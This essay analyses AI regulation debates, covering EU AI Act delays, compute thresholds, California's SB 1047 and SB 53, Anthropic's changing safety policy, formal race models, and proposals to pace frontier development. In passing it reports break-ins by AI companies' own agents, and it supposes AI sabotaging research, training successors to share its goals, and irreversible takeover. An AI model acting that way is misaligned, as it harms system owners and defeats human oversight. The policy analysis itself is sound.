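The Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and August 2028 for other high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The standalone rules will apply 80 months after the Commission proposed them. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready.

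The delay didn't apply to the rules for frontier developers. The duties for general-purpose AI were already in force, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office would still gain the power to enforce them in August 2026. Lawmakers had added the chapter containing these duties after the first draft, but it took effect before the core of that draft did.

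Extra time may not fix the postponed rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, companies will face the same problem in December 2027. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the revision simplifies obligations for smaller organisations but also expands the Act by adding restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent.

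### Compute thresholds and newer training methods

Outside estimates put the original GPT-4's training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 was just below the strongest model of 2023. As budgets grow, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold like this, and Dickinson and Frazier complain that rules meant for a few exceptional models will end up covering many. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold.

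Changes in training methods have also changed what the number measures. When lawmakers chose these thresholds, most of the compute went into one long run over a large body of text, and the usual formula for training compute suits that kind of training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the American threshold only if the law counts both stages. California and New York do count later training, but the developer may not know the total in advance because it can decide to continue once it sees the results.

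Developers also let finished models work longer on each question, which can greatly improve the answers without adding to training compute. Two customers can therefore get very different abilities from the same model, even though its legal status doesn't change. Testing the model at several levels of effort would show this difference, which a count of training operations can't capture.

The Act makes the European threshold somewhat flexible. The Commission can change the figure without a new statute, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The threshold can therefore serve as a first filter, though the Commission's powers help only if officials use them.

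### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill than SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and keep it off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Yearly outside audits would have started in 2026. Thierer objected that California would be regulating companies far beyond its borders.

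Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that its size test could give false reassurance, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models. An expert group he convened then recommended starting with transparency. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but attached much lighter duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It contains no shutdown requirement, compulsory audit or ban on releasing a dangerous model. A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer has to do some extra reporting, whereas SB 1047 might have delayed the model's release.

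It is harder to say whether the veto was right. The veto led to a law that at least one leading developer supported and that took effect on time. But outside audits reappeared in Illinois's law less than two years later, and by then Anthropic was asking for the government to have the power to block releases. If SB 1047 had become law, its audits would have been under way when models with serious hacking ability arrived, though nobody can show that they would have made a difference.

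### Why Anthropic changed its position

The June 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the most detailed account of these choices from inside the industry. He first notes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, then cites the Collingridge dilemma. By his account, Anthropic foresaw in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but was unsure how to test for these risks or reduce them.

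The company therefore backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and argued for a similar federal standard. Governments could later write narrower rules based on what developers disclosed.

Amodei writes in a footnote that Anthropic has also run into this problem several times with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he says, the ones that matter very little may well take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% is an illustration, and he gives no data for it. His account strongly supports the sceptics, because Anthropic's staff knew the models far better than any legislator and could revise the policy whenever they liked, yet they still misjudged what would matter. Amodei says the same concern gave him mixed feelings about SB 1047.

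He changed his view of the timing after Claude Mythos Preview, which he says showed that frontier models pose real risks to banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wants compulsory tests for all models above a compute threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. A public agency or a private body under government inspection could run the tests. The government would be able to block a release only over these four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

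Anthropic preferred to start with disclosure, then gather evidence, then set binding rules. The record only partly supports this sequence, because New York's and Illinois's laws have yet to take effect, and the evidence that Amodei found decisive came from his own company's model. Amodei worries that even current government action is at least a year behind the technology. His account therefore supports the sceptics' view of what lawmakers could have written in 2023, but suggests that lawmakers have since waited too long. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, but it could also gain if they burden its rivals more.

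Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, wrote that Mythos had changed the political debate but not the right answer. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expected compulsory vetting to do little for security and to damage competition. Their position is consistent, but it is unclear what evidence would change it.

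### What happened without a statute

The federal government had no binding statute for frontier models when Mythos appeared, and it improvised. According to the Institute for Law & AI, on 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice this meant withdrawing it from the public. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory licensing. It added that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

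The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's unpublished review framework "voluntary" in name only. Developers bore most of the burdens of licensing without published standards for approval. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which opposes the kind of licensing Anthropic wants, responded by asking Congress for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures.

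This episode weakens the case for waiting more than any single argument does. Thierer and Frazier assume that, without new statutes, courts and existing regulators will handle problems calmly and one at a time. But an official frightened by a new model, with no suitable law to apply, will use whatever power is available. The episode is also a warning for supporters of early rules, because a badly drafted power to block releases could be just as arbitrary.

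### Staged rules

Lawmakers can act early without settling every detail. A staged law might start by requiring frontier developers to report test results. If an approved tester found that a model could break into well-defended networks without expert help, further duties, such as stronger security and testing before release, would begin for models at that level. The legislature could let an agency update the tests each year. The law might expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it.

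Dickinson and Frazier recommend similar tools if lawmakers insist on legislating. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. A *sunrise clause* delays a duty until conditions are met, such as the agency having staff who can read the reports it collects. A compulsory review checks whether the law reduced the harm. Europe's delay worked somewhat like a sunrise clause, except that the EU had to pass another regulation to get it.

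Some theoretical work also supports limits that change with the evidence. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that can learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. The regulator caps how far the company can expand by each date and revises the cap as information arrives. The company can do as it likes below the cap.

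They prove that the right moving cap gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it may have seen bad news or be waiting to see whether any comes, and society gains from that caution because expansion is irreversible. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the moving cap is the only one the regulator will always be willing to stick to. But the model has a single company and a regulator who can enforce the cap perfectly. It doesn't cover actors outside the regulator's reach, or how to measure "expansion" in a real AI system.

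Staged rules have practical weaknesses too. A trigger is only as reliable as its test, and METR's difficulties show how quickly tests stop being useful. An expiry date gives lobbyists a regular chance to end a law that works. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will pass staged rules at all, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision, but the record is a little better than they suggest. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold from 2027, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its main definitions, although the reviewers can only recommend changes. The EU's power to change its threshold goes further.

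The early rules that have aged worst so far are the most rigid ones: a scheme built around a list of uses, deadlines that came before the standards, and thresholds that measure one way of training. Duties to disclose and report have needed much less repair. This suggests that rigidity is more of a problem than earliness, but the evidence is thin. Disclosure rules may have lasted only because they require little, and SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months. This experience is a good reason to make early rules easy to change, though it doesn't yet show that flexible rules make AI safer.

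## The case that rules restrain only developers who obey them

Some critics object that even a perfectly drafted rule binds only the people who follow it. The case for waiting depends on what lawmakers don't yet know, but this objection would apply even if they knew everything. Critics make two versions of it, often without distinguishing them.

The *futility* version goes like this:

1. Most of the danger from AI comes from actors who intend harm or don't care about causing it.
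2. Those actors won't comply with safety rules.
3. A rule changes the behaviour only of those who comply.
4. So a safety rule leaves most of the danger in place.

The *perverse* version adds a race:

1. Complying costs a developer time or money.
2. Outsiders don't pay this cost, so they catch up or pull ahead.
3. Whoever leads has the most influence on how safe the technology is, and outsiders are less careful.
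4. So a safety rule increases the danger.

The two versions depend on different facts. Let A be the risk from compliant developers' own systems and B the risk from outsiders. Suppose a rule cuts A by a share r and raises B by a share k. Total risk falls when

rA > kB.

The futility version of the argument holds if developers who obey the rule pose almost no risk and the rule doesn't change the risk from outsiders. The perverse version holds if the rule raises the risk from outsiders by more than it lowers the risk from developers who obey. If those developers pose a 2% risk, outsiders pose an 8% risk, and the rule halves the first, then it lowers total risk as long as the risk from outsiders rises to less than 9%. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the example shows that a rule can help even when outsiders are four times as dangerous, so it isn't enough to show that they are the larger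 danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise replies that a rule can reduce harm even if some people break it.

### Amodei's claim about authoritarian states

Amodei, who wants more regulation, gave a prominent recent statement of the perverse version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal.

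A national law could bind every company in the country, but it couldn't bind developers abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes denying authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks would slow them by a few years. The democracies could then "spend" this lead on building AI more carefully. In June, he proposed both compulsory testing at home and a coalition of democracies that keeps the supply chain to itself.

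In Amodei's version, the argument that rules backfire limits how long the democracies can delay for the sake of caution, but it doesn't rule out delay altogether. If they are 24 months ahead and careful testing takes six, they still lead by 18. If they are three months ahead, the same testing puts them behind.

Amodei offers little evidence that authoritarian states would refuse every deal, and his company would lose a lot of money if it had to stop. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the remedies in Amodei's essay also suit Anthropic's market position. Amodei's view of slowing down also changed, and by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to pace development.

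A familiar piece of game theory underlies his claim. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. Two powers each choose whether to race. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back.

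Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because they think a race would greatly increase the chance of catastrophe. The numbers above only rank the outcomes, but a different ranking can change a country's best choice. If a race between two powers is dangerous enough to be worth −1 to each, a country whose rival is racing does better to hold back and get 0. Always racing therefore makes sense only if coming second is worse than sharing the risks of a reckless race.

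### Companies that made their safety promises conditional

Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's main reason closely matched the argument that restraint by careful developers can backfire. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

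Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. It explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also cited slow government action and a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would still have had trouble with the thresholds and the security standard.

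In the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the perverse argument is about. A revision in April added only that the company might also pause in other cases. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing".

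The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote to the policy. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the promise was binding.

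Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund accept the collective-action argument and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

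Other companies already had similar clauses. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards on the more protective side. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures for the whole industry, and states that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

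Each clause is reasonable for a company that can't control its rivals, but together the clauses make each company's safeguards depend partly on what it believes about the others. If all the companies expect high standards from one another, they can all keep them. If they believe one is lowering its standards, the clauses allow the rest to follow, even if that belief is wrong. OpenAI's requirement to confirm and announce a change gives some protection against this. A law that bound all of them would give more, so the companies' reasoning is a good argument for domestic regulation, at least where the careless rival is in the same country.

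None of this proves that unilateral restraint backfires. The companies profit from continuing, and Anthropic was acting on a forecast. Later in 2026 Anthropic also moved some way back towards acting alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company decided by 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause is narrower than the old promise, which also covered development, so it costs sales but doesn't in itself slow research.

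### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the perverse argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is c − s, and the team with the most progress wins.

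Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, which is 1 − s if the winner chose safety level s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that much safety (or 1, if Δ/e is larger), and the chance of disaster is

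1 − Δ/e.

Between bitter rivals (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A larger lead lets the winner be safer, which is the reasoning behind Amodei's buffer. Greater enmity makes the winner less safe.

Knowledge also matters, though less obviously. This table gives the average chance of disaster when μ = 1, which means that luck in capability can matter as much as dropping every precaution.

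| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the safest case is the one where teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut them too. The information in the model is about capability, while disclosure laws also make companies reveal their safety practices and accidents. The result is therefore a better reason to be careful about publishing how close the race is than to keep incidents secret.

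Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model has no regulator, but adding a simple rule to it tests the perverse argument. Here the rivals are again bitter, the lead is 0.3, and the rule requires only the leader to keep a minimum level of safety. The result depends on what kind of outsider the follower is.

| Minimum safety for the leader | Who wins | Disaster if the follower cuts only what it must | Disaster if the follower never takes precautions |
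|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 | Follower | 90% | 100% |
| 0.6 | Follower | 70% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Follower | 50% | 100% |
| 1.0 | Follower | 30% | 100% |

As the perverse argument predicts, a mild rule makes the leader lose the race to a follower who takes hardly any precautions. A strict rule also makes the leader lose, but it slows the leader so much that the follower can be careful and still win, so disaster is less likely than with no rule. The perverse argument holds at every level of strictness only if the follower is careless by nature. That may be true of a reckless firm or a terrorist group. It is less obviously true of a large state, which would suffer if it lost control of its own AI. But such a state might use a safe AI to dominate others, which for a bitter rival is as bad as a disaster.

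A rule on one team would look better if any of three other assumptions in the model were changed. The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, so no precaution also makes a product more reliable. It assumes that one team wins permanently. If several companies instead have powerful systems at the same time, each one's precautions reduce some of the risk. It also assumes that the follower's capability doesn't depend on the leader's. If the follower learns by stealing or distilling the leader's models, slowing the leader slows both.

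### Defences that don't need the attacker's consent

Someone who accepts the futility argument might still want protection from AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should put its main defences against misuse downstream of the model, at the places where an attack would have to succeed.

One example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a fake website that steals passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, but the email program can check the link and the browser can block the website. These defences work equally well whether the criminal wrote the message by hand or used a model with no safeguards. The R Street Institute's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* makes the same point with spam filters, which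 fight spam with the same kind of technology that spammers use.

Once a hospital has fixed a flaw in its network, no attacker can use that flaw, whether or not the attacker obeys AI laws. Companies that make DNA to order can also check each order against known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. This could hinder a terrorist who got a recipe for a biological weapon from a model, because the terrorist would still need the material.

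Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this approach with *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They consider nonproliferation brittle because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper and a single leak can defeat the policy. This criticism is persuasive over the long run but weaker over a few months, and a delay of that length can be all that defenders need.

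Suppose a new model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. The developer tells the software's maker privately, and most users install the fix within three months. If outsiders get a comparable model after eight months, most users are already protected. If they get one after a month, they have two months to attack. Downstream defences therefore work better when developers secure their weights and delay wide release, and rules can require both. Some hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody will patch even within three years.

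DNA screening faces a similar objection, since only compliant sellers screen and a buyer can look for a seller that doesn't. It may still be an improvement, because there are far fewer DNA manufacturers than AI users and they ship a physical product. But downstream defence often moves the compliance problem to another industry instead of removing it. Screening also protects least against a state programme, which can make its own DNA.

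### Which rules the objection applies to

The objection is strongest against limits on development, because a rival that ignores them gains time on developers who obey. If that rival is close behind, careless, and able to progress without copying the leader, a country that limits its own developers gives up its lead without preventing the dangerous system from being built.

The futility argument is weakest against rules that prevent accidents in a developer's own systems. Better monitoring could prevent intrusions like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents, even if criminals and foreign governments ignored the rules. The argument's first premise is false here, because the danger came from companies that do follow rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well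 the developer can inspect it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back.

For rules to backfire, compliance must also set developers back substantially. Reporting an incident within 72 hours takes some staff time but doesn't slow a training run. A three-month test before public release is a harder case because it delays revenue that eventually pays for research, although the company can keep using the model internally and start on the next one. A rule that also covered internal use would catch more accidents but reduce the company's lead further.

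Anthropic's February revision makes a similar division. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what its rivals did, because it had found that it could run them alone at reasonable cost. Its promise to stop and its most demanding security standards now depend on what other developers do.

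## The case that rules lower risk even when some ignore them

*AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that a country, like a company, can reasonably adopt some safeguards whatever its rivals do. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, was replying to people who think the United States shouldn't regulate AI until China does.

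Sunstein begins with air pollution. If smoke from a power plant harms the people next door, they can sue the owner, and nobody thinks the court should wait for China to allow similar lawsuits. The same goes for the Clean Air Act, because both the harm and the benefit of reducing it are in America. Climate change is a harder case, since one country's cuts can't stop the warming. Sunstein still thinks those cuts can be worthwhile, because they remove other pollutants that kill people nearby and slightly reduce the damage from warming, including in the country that makes the cuts.

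American AI companies can already be liable for libel, trespass and fraud, and it would be odd to suspend those laws until China adopted them. Sunstein imagines a commission that would go somewhat further than existing law, for example to protect cybersecurity. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are cybersecurity harms that didn't depend on anything China did.

Sunstein supports such a commission only if it protects against serious domestic risks without stifling useful innovation or endangering American interests. For example, he says a rule meant to stop AI from launching cyberattacks could fail this test if it also held back the AI that defends against them. Foreign attackers could then do more damage without having improved. In his view, China's inaction isn't enough reason to reject a domestic rule, but the rule still has to do more good than harm.

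### Catastrophic risk in a race

In a comment below Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon accepted that some AI rules are worth having regardless of competition. But he thought the main dispute was about rules strict enough to make people feel secure against existential risk, which would restrict the same work that might win the race. Reardon noted that people in this debate often assume the winner takes everything once AI passes some level of capability, with a small chance that the same work ruins everyone. Nobody understands these effects as well as they understand emissions.

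The comparison with pollution is weakest if AI development is a winner-take-all race. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a modest cut brings a modest benefit. In such a race, a rule that slows a country by less than its lead may do little harm, but one that slows it by slightly more could decide who controls the technology. Sunstein doesn't address this possibility in his essay, although he does stress the importance of an agreement with China.

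In his 2024 essay, Bengio argued that if people lose control of a superhuman AI, it won't matter which political system they prefer, because the AI won't respect borders. This makes winning a reckless race less valuable. He also worried that governments would act on the familiar danger of a rival's supremacy and dismiss loss of control as speculation.

### Fewer dangerous projects

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a Senate subcommittee that governments could reduce the risk by acting on four factors: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. On access, he compared AI to passenger jets. Accidents are rarer because very few people may fly the jets, and airlines choose them for their skill and trustworthiness.

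The reasoning is easy to write down. If n projects each have an independent yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is close to n × p when the result is small. Halving the number of projects then roughly halves the risk. In his 2023 list of objections and replies, Bengio estimated that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the probability of catastrophe by almost as much.

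But this assumes that the projects a rule stops are as dangerous as the ones it misses, and a licensing rule tends to stop the law-abiding ones. Suppose there are 990 careful projects, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, and ten reckless ones, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The total yearly risk is about 2%. A rule that stopped every careful project and no reckless one would cut the number of projects a hundredfold but only halve the risk.

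To constrain reckless projects that ignore it, a rule has to limit what they can obtain. Bengio raised this point in his U.S. Senate testimony in July 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). He warned that not everyone would obey a law on watermarking AI output, because anyone could take a published model and cheaply retrain it. He suggested that governments stop the release of more large models, which very few companies could produce at the time. Such a rule binds companies that are likely to comply and keeps outsiders from getting their models. An American rule of this kind would achieve less now that DeepSeek and others in China publish their models.

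Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a more radical proposal at the same hearing. He wanted computers to refuse to run any code they couldn't prove safe. A criminal would then have to develop separate hardware, which Russell thought would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This requirement would constrain people who never intended to comply, but it would mean redesigning computers around the world, and older machines would still run any code.

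Bengio also proposes publishing less research, though he admits this would slow careful developers too. It would therefore help only if it slowed outsiders more than careful developers. That is more likely if secret projects are as short of money and scientists as he expects.

He also told the senators that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He referred to his calculations but didn't present them, and he added that some risk would remain, especially from bad actors who don't follow the rules. If those actors account for a tenth of the risk and regulation doesn't affect them, even eliminating the rest would reduce the total only tenfold. A hundredfold reduction requires them to account for at most 1% of the risk, unless the rules also reduce the risk from them.

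A much smaller reduction could still be worthwhile. Bengio wrote in 2024 that lowering the probability of catastrophe would be "a win", and that nobody needs to wait for a perfect solution. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for defense of humanity organization* quotes him as saying that lowering the probability is equivalent to postponing the disaster. If the yearly risk is constant, the average wait in years is one divided by that risk, so cutting the risk from 4% to 2.5% lengthens the wait from 25 years to 40. People could use the extra time to build defences.

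In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) doesn't think rules would be enough, because terrorists may disregard them, some countries may have weak ones, and companies or armies may skimp on safety to compete. He therefore wants a "Plan B" in which nonprofit laboratories in several democracies would develop defensive AI and keep their methods confidential. He also concedes that restricting the most powerful systems to a few laboratories could give the people in charge of them dangerous power, even if those laboratories obey the rules.

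### A break-even calculation

The test of whether a rule removes more risk than it adds also gives a break-even point. With C for the yearly risk from compliant developers, N for the risk from outsiders and k for the factor by which the rule multiplies N, a rule that cuts C by a share r lowers the total (for small risks) if

rC > (k − 1)N.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 3%, N is 1% and the rule halves C. The rule then removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, so it helps as long as k is below 2.5. If C is 1% and N is 3%, the same rule removes 0.5 points and helps only if k is below about 1.17. The table shows the break-even value of k for these and other invented cases.

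| Risk from compliant developers (C) | Risk from outsiders (N) | Rule cuts C by 10% | Rule cuts C by 50% | Rule cuts C by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 1.30 | 2.50 | 3.70 |
| 2% | 2% | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 1% | 3% | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.30 |

If outsiders are the main danger, helping them even slightly can cancel out a weak rule's benefit, but weak rules usually do little to help them. A duty to report accidents might cut C by only 10% and leave k almost exactly 1, in which case it lowers risk in every row. A long halt to training could cut C much more, but it could also raise k well above 1.

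If outsiders depend on copying the leading models, a rule that slows the leaders can even lower k below 1. With C at 1%, N at 3%, r at 0.5 and k at 0.8, total risk falls from 4% to 2.9%, and more than half of that reduction is in the risk from people who never obeyed the rule.

To measure C and N, researchers would have to count events smaller than catastrophes, such as break-ins by AI agents and thefts of model weights, and compare the counts before and after a rule. They would also need to allow for better reporting, because a rule that makes companies disclose accidents could make these events appear more common. A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the rule had worked. If the yearly risk is 3%, there is a 74% chance of ten years without one, and halving the risk raises that chance only to 86%.

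To estimate k, researchers would need to know at least how much outsiders gain by copying, whether their lag shrinks after the rule takes effect, whether rival states spend more in response, and whether the rule deprives defenders of useful tools, as in Sunstein's example. They would also have to compare risk over the whole period rather than a single year, because a pause might reduce this year's risk but allow a careless rival to take the lead three years later.

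### A proposal to slow American developers

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, the group's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which began with international coordination. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* considers what the United States could do alone. That paper followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The group wrote the paper in about a week and calls its ideas tentative.

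Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training but still bring in revenue. The group sees the pause as a stopgap because companies could prepare training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

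A second option would let some training continue. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary AI research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the 25%. If a company used this share to improve its models, its competitors could read the research. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make it less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with about 5% for safety while auditors learn how to run the system.

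The government could restrict the AI that companies use in their own AI research, as an alternative to dividing up computing power. For example, it might allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow progress a lot if AI greatly speeds up research, and would be a small burden otherwise. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its own goals. Auditors would need to recognise when someone was using a model for AI research, which the group expects to take some practice.

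It considers a limit on risk itself the best option, if governments can run such a system well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a monthly maximum. A company could then move faster by using safer methods. But the assessors would have to make subjective judgments under heavy pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could use those judgments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

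### The estimated fall from 75% to 40%

To show how a risk limit might work, the AI Futures Project imagines that AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task. In this example, the limit lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. The percentages are illustrative judgments that are not based on experiments or past cases.

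With three frontier companies, the group converts the 40% into an average limit of roughly 1% per company per month. If the companies' risks are independent, this adds up to a total risk of 40% over about 17 months. At full speed, a 75% risk over 18 months would mean about 2.5% per company per month. But a slowdown is meant to lengthen the period, and over 30 months each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The assessors would therefore have to distinguish between very small probabilities of an event that has never happened.

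Even the lower figure would be a very high risk for a government to permit. The group points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It defends the 1% limit only as an improvement on a much worse alternative. Readers who think the chance of takeover at full speed is nearer 2% than 75% will see much less benefit in slowing down, and may reasonably worry more about China.

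### The American lead over China

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months. If American developers stopped, the group thinks China would take about a year to match today's best American models, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If both estimates are right, Chinese developers without new American work to copy would advance at between one-third and two-thirds of their current speed.

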